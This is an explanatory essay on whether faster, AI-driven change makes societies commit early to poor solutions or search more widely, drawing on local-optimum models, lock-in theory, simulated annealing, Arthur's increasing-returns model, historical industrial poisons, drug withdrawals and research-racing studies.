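# Does faster, AI-driven change lock in poor solutions early or search more widely first?

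## What does it mean for a society to settle on a local optimum?

A local optimum is an answer to a problem that no small change improves, although a quite different answer would be better. The term comes from mathematics, and economists, organisation theorists and philosophers of science have borrowed it to describe how whole groups get stuck with a technical standard, law, research method or moral norm that works tolerably but falls well short of what they could have had. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the idea newly relevant because it may speed up how societies propose answers, try them and commit to them. Some researchers expect this to lock in poor answers sooner, while others expect it to let people try far more answers before they settle. The outcome depends much less on speed alone than on how fast people search and judge compared with how fast they commit.

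An imaginary town's bus service shows how a society can get stuck on a local optimum. Passengers can buy tickets from the driver or before boarding, they can board by the front door only or by any door, and stops can be close together or far apart. These three choices, with two options each, give eight possible services. Those eight are the town's solution space, meaning all the possible answers to a problem, whether or not anyone has tried them. Suppose the town could score each one out of 100.

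| Tickets | Doors | Stops | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the driver | Front | Close | 60 |
| Prepaid | Front | Close | 50 |
| From the driver | All | Close | 40 |
| From the driver | Front | Far | 55 |
| Prepaid | All | Close | 58 |
| Prepaid | Front | Far | 52 |
| From the driver | All | Far | 35 |
| Prepaid | All | Far | 80 |

The town starts with the service in the top row. Prepayment alone costs money for ticket machines and saves little time, since everyone still queues at the front door. Opening all the doors while the driver sells tickets lets people ride without paying. Spreading out the stops makes passengers walk further and wait in longer queues. Making two changes at once still leaves the town worse off, but making all three raises the score to 80. If a cautious council tests one change at a time and keeps only what helps, every test will seem to support keeping the current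 service, and the score will stay at 60.

If the scores are heights, the eight services form a landscape with two hills, one of 60 and one of 80. Researchers call a landscape with many such hills rugged. Gerrits and Marks's *The evolution of Wright's (1932) adaptive field to contemporary interpretations* (2014) traces this idea from evolutionary biology into the social sciences. A landscape has more than one hill because choices interact. All-door boarding, for example, helps or hurts depending on how people pay. Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997) models organisations whose attributes interact, and finds that an organisation's form at its founding has a lasting effect because it influences which peak the organisation reaches. Likewise, if the town had begun with any two of the three new features, the best single step would have taken it straight to 80. Marengo, Settepanella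 and Valente (2023) make the general point that local adaptation drives people to the closest peak, which may be very far from the best one.

With eight options the council could try them all, but thirty yes-or-no choices give more than a billion combinations, too many for anyone to try. A given institution may or may not face a rugged landscape. According to *Interdependence, Complementarity, and Ruggedness of Performance Landscapes*, scholars disagree about how complementarity (choices that make one another more valuable) affects ruggedness, and some formal models have only a single peak. Anyone who claims that a society is stuck on a low peak therefore has to show that the landscape has more than one.

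### Exploration and exploitation

Groups can also stop searching too early when a series of small improvements would lead them to the best solution. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) distinguished exploration, trying new options, from exploitation, using and refining the best option known so far. The two compete for the same money and attention. An organisation that only explores spends its resources on experiments and gets little benefit from them. One that only exploits is likely to end in what March called "suboptimal stable equilibria".

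March thought that exploitation tends to win out over exploration because its returns are quick, close by and fairly certain. The returns to exploration come late, often go to somebody else, and frequently don't come at all. An organisation that learns from experience will therefore learn to exploit. The advantage then compounds, because practising an activity improves its returns, which encourages more practice. People can become so good at an inferior method that a superior one they have no experience with looks worse whenever they try it.

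March then built a simulation in which learning speed could vary. Fifty people hold beliefs about thirty yes-or-no facts, and an organisational "code" of shared beliefs starts out blank. In each round, people adopt the code's beliefs at one rate, and the code adopts, at another rate, the majority view of the people whose beliefs are currently more accurate than its own. Nobody observes reality directly. He ran the process eighty times for each setting. It converges when everyone agrees with the code, rightly or wrongly, and beliefs stop changing.

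Faster learning brought that state on sooner, but how much of the final agreement was true depended on who learned quickly. Results were by far the best when the code learned quickly from people who were slow to adopt it, because the code can learn only from people who deviate from it. If everyone conforms at once, their private insights disappear along with their errors.

Some further results are relevant to what a society could do about this. A mixture of fast and slow learners ended with more knowledge than a uniform group with the same average speed. Most of the gains along the way came from the slow learners but went to the fast ones, so nobody has an obvious private reason to learn slowly. Where newcomers conformed quickly, moderate staff turnover improved the code, even though the recruits knew less than the people they replaced. When each fact had a 2 per cent chance of flipping in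 every round, the code of a group without turnover improved at first, then decayed until it was no better than guesswork. Turnover of 10 per cent per round kept the code moderately accurate.

These results come from a computer model with a right answer built in. The model scores each of the thirty facts separately, so there is no local optimum short of that answer. The group stops short because its members no longer disagree. A society can therefore settle too early in two ways, which need different remedies. It can get stuck at a local optimum, or its members can all agree while they could still improve their answer step by step.

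### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and choices. It can be mild, as when a town gets the better bus service in either five years or fifteen, depending on what happened earlier. Lock-in is the strong form. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could make some arrangements last for millions of years. It also gives the most careful definition of lock-in. A feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any serious probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that an observer far better informed than anyone alive would assign, while still treating things like the weather as chance.

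The definition was meant for humanity's long-term future, but it also works over decades. Suppose such an observer gives the bus town an even chance of running the better service thirty years from now. If the council then signs a long contract for single-door buses and the estimate drops to 5 per cent, that counts as lock-in. If the estimate dropped only to 40 per cent, the contract would still matter, but less.

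The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), accepts the definition and concludes that lock-in is a matter of degree. No sharp boundary separates it from other path dependence, because nobody has fixed how much uncertainty counts as "notable" or how large a reduction counts as "significant". He also rejects defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because people in power may be able to change their society but never do so, and the word should cover that as one of its central cases.

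A locked-in answer need not be bad. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to make some basic human rights predictably safe for a very long time. They also admit that their definition of lock-in fails to distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind. That distinction matters here because whether a commitment is premature depends on how uncertainty fell and whether anyone learned anything in the process.

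### What can go faster

Societies settle through repeated cycles in which someone proposes an option, people try it and judge the results, and they keep it or replace it. Search, evaluation and commitment can each speed up independently. Search goes faster when people try more new options per year, for instance because an AI system drafts two hundred timetables in an afternoon and the town can run ten of them instead of one. Evaluation goes faster when there is less time between trying an option and knowing how good it is (the evaluation lag). Commitment goes faster when an option becomes too hard to abandon sooner, because the town has rebuilt its depots and passengers have chosen homes near the new stops.

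Knudsen and Levinthal's *Two Faces of Search* (2007) gives a reason to distinguish search from evaluation. People have to construct their options, and then they judge them imperfectly. Formal models of learning had included the first point but largely ignored the second. Imperfect evaluation matters a good deal for AI because a fast score can be wrong. If a simulation scores a timetable in seconds but gets the number of fare dodgers wrong, the evaluation lag continues until somebody discovers the error.

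A slow process does not guarantee a considered result either. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that the European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act while the technology kept changing. It also warns that the EU's efforts risk being premature and could tie institutions to a regulatory path that does not fit how AI develops. A law is premature if it is passed before the relevant knowledge is available, however long the drafting took.

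### The two rival claims

On the entrenchment view, rapid cycles fix the first workable answer in place. *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) makes the theoretical claim that tools that let systems adapt faster can also make them lock in faster. March's compounding may explain why. If every round of use makes the current option a little better and its rivals relatively a little worse, then more rounds per year make the rivals drop out earlier, perhaps before anyone has given them a fair trial. One example of what could be lost is the approach that now dominates AI research, which spent decades as a minority programme after an earlier consensus had largely discarded it. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Evans, 2026) recalls this history in calling for institutions that protect diverse attention. Because the minority programme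 survived, the case is better evidence that neglected alternatives can be valuable than that speed eliminates them.

On the exploration view, faster cycles allow more attempts and quicker correction. Suppose each fresh attempt has a 5 per cent chance of landing on a better hill. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent with ten independent attempts and about 92 per cent with fifty. A society that can also detect and undo its mistakes quickly has less to lose from each one, so it can try bolder changes. This seems right, but the arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, and extra attempts help only if some of them land far from the current answer. The council in the bus town could run a thousand trials of single changes and never reach the score of 80.

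Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI leads people to search more widely. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) combines both views in one economic model. Firms innovate by combining existing ideas, and each firm chooses how far apart those ideas should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but pay more when they do. A successful firm holds a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it. AI makes every combination easier to achieve, especially distant ones, which encourages firms to try them. But it also helps competitors, so innovations arrive more often, monopolies end sooner, and a successful distant combination earns less. Under certain conditions, automating more research tasks first pushes firms towards distant ideas and then, past a threshold, back towards incremental ones. The paper also identifies a condition under which firms,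 left to themselves, choose more incremental work than is best for society.

That view is theoretical, and other theoretical work reaches a different conclusion, so logic alone can't settle which is right. Bazzichi and colleagues report that two models by the economist Joshua Gans produce the opposite order, in which modest AI favours incremental research and only highly capable AI favours novelty. Gans gives rivalry between innovators a much smaller role, which may explain some of the difference.

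### The trouble with the score

The single score used so far for the bus town hides a judgement about how much each measure matters. Suppose the score is the plain average of speed and ease of access. The old service gets 40 for speed and 80 for access, an average of 60, and the new one gets 100 and 60, an average of 80. A resident who walks with difficulty might give access four-fifths of the weight. The old service would then score 72 and the new one 68, so the old service, which the planners call a trap, would be better for her.

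Engineers face such trade-offs as well, but buyers of a machine can often agree on what it is for, or buy different machines. People who disagree about their town's bus network or their country's constitution still have to share one. March noted that what is good for one part of an organisation is not always good for another part, for the larger society, or at a different time. Even scientists can disagree about what counts as better. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that present scientific knowledge is almost certainly a local optimum. He gives every possible framework *f* an explanatory cost *C(f)*, made up of what the framework fails to predict, how hard it is to calculate with, and how far it obscures the structure of nature. He claims that small changes to the current framework no longer lower *C* appreciably, although some very different framework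 has a lower *C*. But the formula sets no weights for the three parts, so two scientists who agreed on every fact could still rank two frameworks differently. The thesis also has to rest on case studies, because no one can measure *C* for a framework that has not been invented.

The difficulty is greater with values, because changing them also changes how people judge the result. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of agriculture, which brought people together in larger groups, favoured hierarchical political organisation, and probably shifted values from egalitarianism towards an acceptance of hierarchy. People raised after the shift would judge the new order by their new values and find it satisfactory. Their descendants might call it progress, while the foragers would presumably have called it a disaster. No neutral standard can settle the disagreement, or at least none that both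 sides would accept.

People can still call one arrangement inferior to another, without first agreeing on the weights, if it does worse on every measure that anybody cares about. Otherwise, it makes more sense to examine how a society settled than to ask whether it found the optimum. That means asking whether people compared real alternatives, whether those who bear the burdens had a say in how they were scored, and whether a later generation could reconsider the choice. Finnveden and colleagues lean toward this approach when they suggest that an institution might well be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

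## If everything speeds up equally, does anything change?

If search, evaluation and commitment all ran ten times faster, a society would compare the same number of options, learn the same things about them and settle on the same answer, only sooner. Speed changes the quality of the answer when some of these steps speed up more than others. A toy model with invented numbers can show how large the effect might be.

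### A toy model of search and commitment

Suppose a society tries new options at an average rate of *s* a year. Each option has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and people learn that quality as soon as they try it. Commitment arrives at random, at an average rate of *c* a year. When it arrives, the society adopts the best option it has tried and keeps it for good. If it has tried nothing, it adopts an untested option, which is worth 0.5 on average.

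The result depends on how many options the society gets through before it commits. The best of *n* options has an average quality of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.5 for one option, 0.67 for two and 0.91 for ten. Let *r* = *s*/*c*, the average number of trials before commitment. At any moment, the next event is another trial with probability *r*/(1 + *r*) and commitment with probability 1/(1 + *r*). Averaging over every possible number of trials gives

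expected quality = 1 − ln(1 + *r*)/*r* + 0.5/(1 + *r*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The two rates enter the formula only through their ratio. With ten trials a year and a commitment every ten years on average, *r* is 100 and the expected quality is 0.96. If both rates rise tenfold, *r* is still 100 and the expected quality is still 0.96, though the society typically gets there in one year instead of ten. If only commitment speeds up, the figure drops to 0.81. If only search speeds up, it rises to 0.99.

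Faster search adds little in this example because the society already tries a great many options. A society that tries only one option on average before committing scores 0.56, and searching ten times faster would raise its score to 0.81.

So far, people have known immediately how good each option is. Now suppose they find out only after an evaluation lag of *L* years. If the society commits before the first results arrive, it chooses blindly and gets an average quality of 0.5. The probability that it has not committed by year *L* is e^(−*cL*), and in that case the model works as before from then on. The expected quality is therefore e^(−*cL*) times the earlier result, plus (1 − e^(−*cL*)) times 0.5.

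| What runs ten times faster | Quality with no lag | Quality with a fixed five-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Search | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Commitment | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Search and commitment | 0.96 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, the society tries a hundred options a year but still does no better than picking one at random, because it has less than a 1 per cent chance of waiting long enough to see any results. More search would not fix this. Even at the original pace of commitment, unlimited search would raise the score only from 0.78 to 0.80, whereas halving the lag would raise it to 0.86. If search and commitment both run ten times faster, the lag must fall from five years to six months to keep the score at 0.78.

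The model leaves out a good deal. Its options are unrelated to one another, so a search can't get stuck on a local optimum. Commitment happens by chance, whereas real people often commit because others already have (increasing returns) and sometimes wait because they expect to learn more. Commitment is also permanent, which overstates the harm of early mistakes that people can undo. Finally, the model doesn't count the benefit of getting a good answer nine years sooner, which for a medical treatment could easily matter more than a small loss of quality.

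### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing, a computer method for searching rugged landscapes, is useful for understanding how speed affects a search that can get stuck. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain that it imitates a solid that cools slowly until it freezes in its lowest-energy arrangement. At each step, the program picks a neighbouring option at random and moves there if it is at least as good as the current one. If the option is worse by *x*, the program still moves there with probability e^(−*x*/*T*), where *T* is called the temperature. At high temperatures the search wanders widely. As the temperature falls, it accepts fewer moves to worse options and eventually stays on one hill.

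In the bus town, the current service scores 60 and a better one scores 80. The gentlest route between them is to spread out the stops (55), then introduce prepayment (52), then open all the doors (80). The search must accept losses of 5 points and 3 points, or 8 in all, and the chance that it accepts both when they come up is e^(−8/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. That chance is 37 per cent at a temperature of 8, just under 2 per cent at 2, and about one in 3,000 at 1. A search that cools too early is therefore likely to stay at 60.

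Hajek's *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988) shows how slow the cooling has to be. Suppose the temperature at step *t* is *k*/log(1 + *t*), where *k* is a constant. The probability that the search is at the global optimum, the best option anywhere, approaches 1 if and only if *k* is at least the depth of the deepest trap. A trap's depth is how far the search must descend before it can reach something better, and in the bus town this depth is 8.

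Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis give the intuition. Under this schedule, the chance of escaping from the low hill at step *t* is roughly *t*^(−8/*k*). If *k* is 8, the chance is 1/*t*. Over an endless run those chances add up to infinity, so the search will always leave the low hill again, however late it lands there. If *k* is 4, the chance is 1/*t*², the sum is finite, and the search may stay on the low hill forever. Leaving the high hill means losing 28 points, which at *k* = 8 becomes rare enough that the search eventually settles there.

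The *t* in Hajek's condition counts steps, not calendar time. A computer that runs ten times as fast goes through the same steps at the same temperatures, so it has the same chance of success in a tenth of the time. The search does worse when the temperature falls too far per step. If the analogy holds for societies, rapid change does no harm as long as people become less willing to try unpromising options only as they learn from more trials, rather than with the passage of time.

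The theorem is a weak guide to any search that has to finish, though. With *k* at 8, the search needs about 3,000 steps to cool to a temperature of 1 and about 9 million to cool to 0.5. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that the constants in the theory are too large to show that annealing is better than checking every option. Programmers often cool much faster than Hajek's condition allows, with mixed results. In one set of comparisons they describe, the choice of cooling schedule changed the quality of the answer by as much as 10 per cent. A program can also remember the best option it has visited and go back to it, whereas a town that has sold its old buses would have to pay to replace them.

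### What would fail to keep up?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine all the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 taking place in the decade after 1925. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they'd had only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

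MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to do research will probably cause a "century in a decade" of technological progress. They accept that a perfectly uniform speed-up would not change the course of history. They worry about "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while human thought, conversation and learning do not. They compare it to living through the same hundred years of technology with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They claim that people would struggle to make good decisions in time, but not that faster progress would be worse overall.

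This asymmetry can lead to premature commitment when people commit to something before deliberating on it, for instance because millions adopt a product before anyone has studied its effects, or because a crisis forces a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse have such cases in mind when they say that people would face more pressure to act quickly. If a new technology becomes entrenched only after a parliament has debated it for three years, slow human deliberation delays commitment as well as evaluation, so a faster search only helps.

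Evaluation would speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can test ideas by reasoning or simulation, and slower progress in particle physics and drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. Rules also cause some delay. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

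A government can shorten a notice period, but not the time a slow poison takes to act. White phosphorus caused a jaw disease in match workers. In a history of the disease, Fischer reports that in nineteenth-century case records from Zürich, symptoms began five years after people started the work. Modern drugs can have similar delays. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) found in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* that for 31 per cent of the withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, at least five years passed before anyone published a report of the harm.

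### Do societies also learn to adapt faster?

One reply, from the Roots of Progress blog post *Do we get better or worse at adapting to change?*, is that people have become better at adapting even relative to the pace of change. They detect problems earlier, as when scientists noticed that new chemicals were depleting the ozone layer and forecast the effects before there was widespread harm. They also respond faster, thanks to instant news, global transport and flexible manufacturing. In the toy model, this would mean a shorter evaluation lag, or commitments that are easier to undo.

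The post supports this by comparing two industrial poisons. By its dating, manufacturers began using white phosphorus in matches in 1830, and governments did not widely ban it until 1912, more than 80 years later. Radium paint, which made watch dials glow in the dark, came into use around 1914 and, like white phosphorus, destroyed workers' jaws. The post estimates that manufacturers gave it up by 1960 or 1970, after at most 56 years. It presents these as off-the-cuff examples and says that confirmation bias may have affected the choice and that nothing guarantees the trend will continue.

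The comparison looks different when the delay is split into the time taken to discover the harm and the time taken to end it. Stockman's 1899 article *On the Cause of So-Called Phosphorous Necrosis of the Jaw in Match-Workers* dates the first phosphorus matches to 1833 in Vienna. A doctor there published the first nine cases of the disease in 1845, and Fischer names Finland as the first country to ban the substance, in 1872. For radium, Coursey's *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (2022) dates the commercial paint to 1913. The women who painted the dials shaped their brushes with their lips and so swallowed radium. In 1924 a dentist treating a former painter suspected a link between the paint and her illness. According to Frame's *Radioluminescent Items*, painters seem to have stopped using their lips by 1926, but radium stayed in use in watches until about 1968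 and in clocks until about 1978.

| Interval | White phosphorus | Radium paint |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use to recognised harm | 12 years (1833–1845) | 11 years (1913–1924) |
| Recognised harm to first major remedy | 27 years (to Finland's ban, 1872) | 2 years (to the end of lip-pointing, 1926) |
| Commercial use to wide abandonment | 79 years (to 1912) | 65 years (to 1978) |

Detection took almost equally long in both cases. Nearly all the improvement came in the response, and even that depends on what counts as a response. The radium industry could make the work much safer without giving up the paint, because changing how painters held their brushes removed the main route by which radium entered their bodies. Match factories had no equally simple fix, because workers also breathed phosphorus vapour. The Health Physics Society attributes the later disappearance of radium lighting mainly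 to concerns about swallowing radium, and adds that substitutes such as tritium had become available. Comparing Finland's ban with the last radium clock would suggest that society reacted faster to phosphorus.

The long delay over phosphorus did not come from ignorance or slow communications either. *Phosphor-Necrosis*, a medical notice from 1865, reports that experiments had already shown red phosphorus to be a harmless substitute and that a doctor wanted white phosphorus banned by law. Devlin (2023), in *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'*, finds that Britain still hesitated to ban it in 1899, when safety matches were on sale, mainly for fear of losing match exports to countries without such restrictions. Parliament did not pass a ban until 1908. The response to radium was also uneven. Company managers, supported by some scientists and physicians, at first denied that it had caused the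 illnesses, and Coursey notes that the American Medical Association kept approving radium solutions for internal use until 1932.

Two poisons are too few to establish a trend, but Onakpoya and colleagues studied 462 withdrawn drugs. The median time from launch to the first published report of harm was eight years for the whole sample and four for drugs launched after 1960. The median time from that report to the first withdrawal anywhere was six years for the whole sample and three for the newer drugs. Among the newer drugs, though, the time from report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently, and quicker reports of harm were not associated with quicker withdrawals.

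The sample also makes recent decades look better than they were. A drug launched in 2005 could enter it only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, so the longest delays for recent drugs are missing. This weakens the evidence that detection has sped up, but strengthens the evidence that the response has not steadily improved. One possible explanation is that regulators now wait for better evidence. Case reports, often of single patients, were the basis for 85 per cent of withdrawals among drugs launched in the 1950s, but only 35 per cent among the 26 launched between 2000 and 2008. Waiting for better evidence would make some of the remaining delay useful, because a hasty withdrawal can deprive patients of a drug that works.

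Adaptation has probably sped up, but in the toy model, if search and commitment both ran ten times faster, a five-year lag would have to fall to six months to leave the result unchanged. If the lag only halved, the expected quality would be 0.54, barely better than a blind choice. AI might well shorten the part of the lag that people spend collecting and reading reports. But where the harm itself takes five years to appear, people can avoid a blind choice only by committing more slowly, and can limit the damage from one only by keeping it reversible.

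## Why do competitors commit before the alternatives have been tested?

In the toy model, commitment happened by chance. Real adopters, firms and scientists usually have reasons to commit early, and each may be acting sensibly. An option can become more attractive because others have already chosen it, and a team that keeps testing may lose to a rival that stops.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

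The economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (working paper 1983, journal version 1989) set out the standard model of how early choices influence later ones. In the model, two new technologies compete to replace an outdated one.

Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose technology A or B and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, so each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, partly because makers learn from use how to improve a design and partly because users gain from sharing a standard. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* points out that a railway benefits more from a track gauge when more of the lines it connects to use the same one.

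For someone who prefers A, the payoffs are

A: *a* + *r* × *n*A

B: *b* + *r* × *n*B

where *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of earlier adopters, *r* is the gain from each of them, and *a* − *b* is how strongly she prefers A when nobody has adopted either. She goes against her own taste and picks B once B's lead in adopters exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. People who prefer B follow the mirror image of this rule.

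Suppose the preference gap is 10, the gain is 1 per earlier adopter, and anyone who is exactly torn joins the majority. While the lead is below 10, everybody follows their own taste, so each new adopter is equally likely to move the lead one step towards A or one step towards B, a process called a random walk. Once either technology leads by 10, even people who would have preferred the other one choose it, so the lead can only grow.

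A fair random walk takes *N*² steps on average to get *N* steps from its start in either direction. Lock-in at a lead of 10 therefore takes about 100 adoptions. If the gain per earlier adopter is 2, a lead of 5 is enough, and lock-in takes about 25 adoptions.

When preferences are equally strong, each technology wins half the time. If the people who like A preferred it by 30 instead of 10, B would need a lead of 30 to win them over, and A would win three times out of four. B would still win one time in four, only because of the order in which people arrived.

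In the model, most adopters can end up worse off even though nobody makes a mistake. In one version, all adopters have the same tastes and chance plays no part. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 1 more to each adopter after that, while B starts at 5 and rises by 3 each time. The first person chooses A, which makes A better still for the second, so one adoption is enough to ensure that nobody ever tries B. The tenth adopter gets 19. If all ten had chosen B, the tenth would have got 32, and everyone from the fourth onwards would have been better off.

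### When the pace of adoption matters

Arthur deliberately made payoffs depend on the number of adopters and not on time. As in the toy model, a uniform speed-up therefore changes only the date of lock-in. If people arrive in the same order, the same option wins whether ten or a hundred of them adopt each year.

If evaluation takes a fixed time, faster adoption makes lock-in more likely before the results are known. Suppose one of the technologies has a defect that takes five years to show. At ten adoptions a year, there is a 68 per cent chance that neither technology has locked in by then, so later adopters can still take the defect into account. At a hundred a year, the chance is about 0.3 per cent.

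A larger gain per adopter does harm differently, by moving the barriers closer. With a gain of 2 and only ten adoptions a year, the chance that the contest is still open after five years drops from 68 to 11 per cent. A company that gets better at turning each customer's experience into improvements could therefore shorten the contest even without attracting customers faster. The improvements would be real, but fewer people would choose freely before the outcome was settled.

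Arthur's conclusions depend on the gains continuing. If both technologies stop improving, they can share the market indefinitely. They can also share it if wider adoption makes a technology more expensive, as happens with hydroelectric power once builders have used the best dam sites. The adopters in his model can't delay their choice to see what happens, and nobody owns either technology, so no firm can cut its price to build an early lead. Arthur wrote that the model's relevance to the actual economy still had to be proven, and the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the best-known historical examples.

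### Who pays for the trial?

In Arthur's model, adopters know the return they would get from each technology. When adopters don't know this, someone has to try the unfamiliar technology, and that person bears the cost while others get most of the benefit.

Mathematicians study this as the bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payoffs and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Each play gives both a payoff and information that may improve later plays, so the gambler must balance exploration against exploitation.

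Suppose an established technology yields a benefit of 60 to each user. A new one has a 30 per cent chance of yielding 100 and a 70 per cent chance of yielding 20, which averages 44. The first person to try it loses 16 on average. If the result is good, everyone who comes later gains 40 by switching, and if it is bad, they stay where they are, so each later adopter gains 12 on average from the trial. With two or more later adopters, the trial is worthwhile for the group. But if each adopter considers only their own benefit, nobody goes first.

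A single gambler making every play would take the later benefits into account, and so would an authority choosing for everyone. Cowan (1991), in *Tortoises and Hares*, models technologies of unknown merit under this kind of central control. He finds that intervention can raise the expected value of the whole sequence of adoptions, but one technology still comes to dominate the market, and it isn't necessarily the best one.

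Bad luck can lead a careful planner to abandon a good technology too early. A technology that works in 70 per cent of trials will fail in both of its first two trials 9 per cent of the time. If the planner then drops it, nobody collects any more evidence about it, and the mistake can last. Overrating a technology tends to be corrected, because people who keep using it find out that it is worse than they thought. Increasing returns make it harder to go back to an abandoned technology, because the one in use keeps improving and the abandoned one does not.

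The evaluation lag matters too, because a trial helps only people who have yet to choose when its result comes in. In the example, if fewer than two of them remain, even a planner who cares about everybody should skip the trial. With faster adoption, people who would have benefited from the trial may choose before the result arrives.

Someone with no rivals or followers can also settle early. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models one person who becomes more productive with a technology by using it, up to a limit. The person loses some of that expertise when moving to a better technology, and loses more in a bigger leap. The prospect of a temporary drop in productivity may stop the person from moving up at all. March makes a similar point about people who become too good at an inferior method. This loss of expertise discourages the large changes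 needed to get off a local optimum.

Firms that can choose when to adopt a new technology would each like another firm to go first and reveal whether it works. But a firm that waits may lose the advantage of being first. Jaske (2023) models an incumbent and a challenger who face this choice with an innovation of uncertain quality. As the advantage of being first grows, waiting to learn becomes less attractive.

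### What racing does to quality

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured the effect of rewarding the first team to finish in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. To find a protein's shape, researchers usually grow crystals of it, pass X-rays through them and fit a model to the resulting pattern. Spending extra months on the crystals or the model can make the result more accurate. But the first team to finish gets most of the credit, so a team that keeps improving its work risks losing that credit to a rival.

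The field suits such a study because researchers deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores them by objective measures of accuracy. Hill and Stein examined 20,434 structures. They predicted how often other researchers would cite each one, using facts that scientists would have known in advance, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They compared high-potential structures, at the 90th percentile of these predictions, with low-potential ones at the 10th.

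Teams raced each other to solve about 10 per cent of the high-potential structures and 6 per cent of the low-potential ones. Low-potential structures usually took about 1.8 years from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, and high-potential ones took about two and a half months less. Scientists did less careful work on the high-potential proteins, which they considered the most important, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

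Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity, in case important ones are harder to solve, reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care much less about publishing first, and they published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories.

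The structural-genomics groups were faster overall, partly because they often deposited a structure without writing a paper. Comparing overall speed would therefore mislead, so Hill and Stein compared how each group's work changed with a protein's potential. The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while the other researchers spent less time on them. Relative to the structural-genomics groups, competition made the other researchers finish high-potential structures more than four months sooner than low-potential ones, and lowered the quality of the high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups did work of similar quality on the least promising proteins, where they had little reason to race.

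Quality also fell somewhat as potential rose in the structural-genomics groups. These groups may race a little too, or important proteins may be harder in ways that the adjustments miss. Hill and Stein think the 0.4 figure is probably conservative for this reason.

They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project of their own. Those told a rival was probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those told there was probably no rival. The checks they planned fell much less, by 3.4 per cent on an index of six checks. Researchers in other fields also said they would hurry. People may not do what they predict, but the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so harder proteins can't explain the difference.

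Competitors rush even though finishing second still brings some reward. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention.

This is strong evidence that racing makes people stop testing sooner, but not evidence of lock-in, because later deposits of the same proteins recovered about 75 per cent of the lost quality. Improving a structure usually requires a completely new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Once a better structure exists, though, other scientists can simply use it. A rushed product whose users depend on one another would be harder to replace, because a better version would also have to overcome its lead in adopters.

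### Why firms choose the quick project

Racing can also change which projects firms attempt. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, model firms that choose among inventions. They find that firms race towards easy but less valuable projects, and that firms also favour difficult inventions where they can keep a larger share of the value. The market can therefore err towards work that is too hard as well as too easy.

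A simpler example shows the pull of the easy project. Two firms each choose between a quick treatment worth 70, which takes six months on average, and a better one worth 100, which takes two years on average. Completion times are random, with the same chance of success at every moment, and whoever finishes first takes the whole market. A firm on the quick project then has an 80 per cent chance of beating a rival on the better one. Ignoring research costs and the cost of delay, one firm can expect to earn:

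| The firm's project | Rival chooses the better treatment | Rival chooses the quick treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Better treatment | 50 | 20 |
| Quick treatment | 56 | 35 |

The quick treatment pays more whatever the rival does, so both firms choose it, and each expects 35. Each would have expected 50 if both had worked on the better treatment. A firm without a rival would choose the better treatment and get the full 100.

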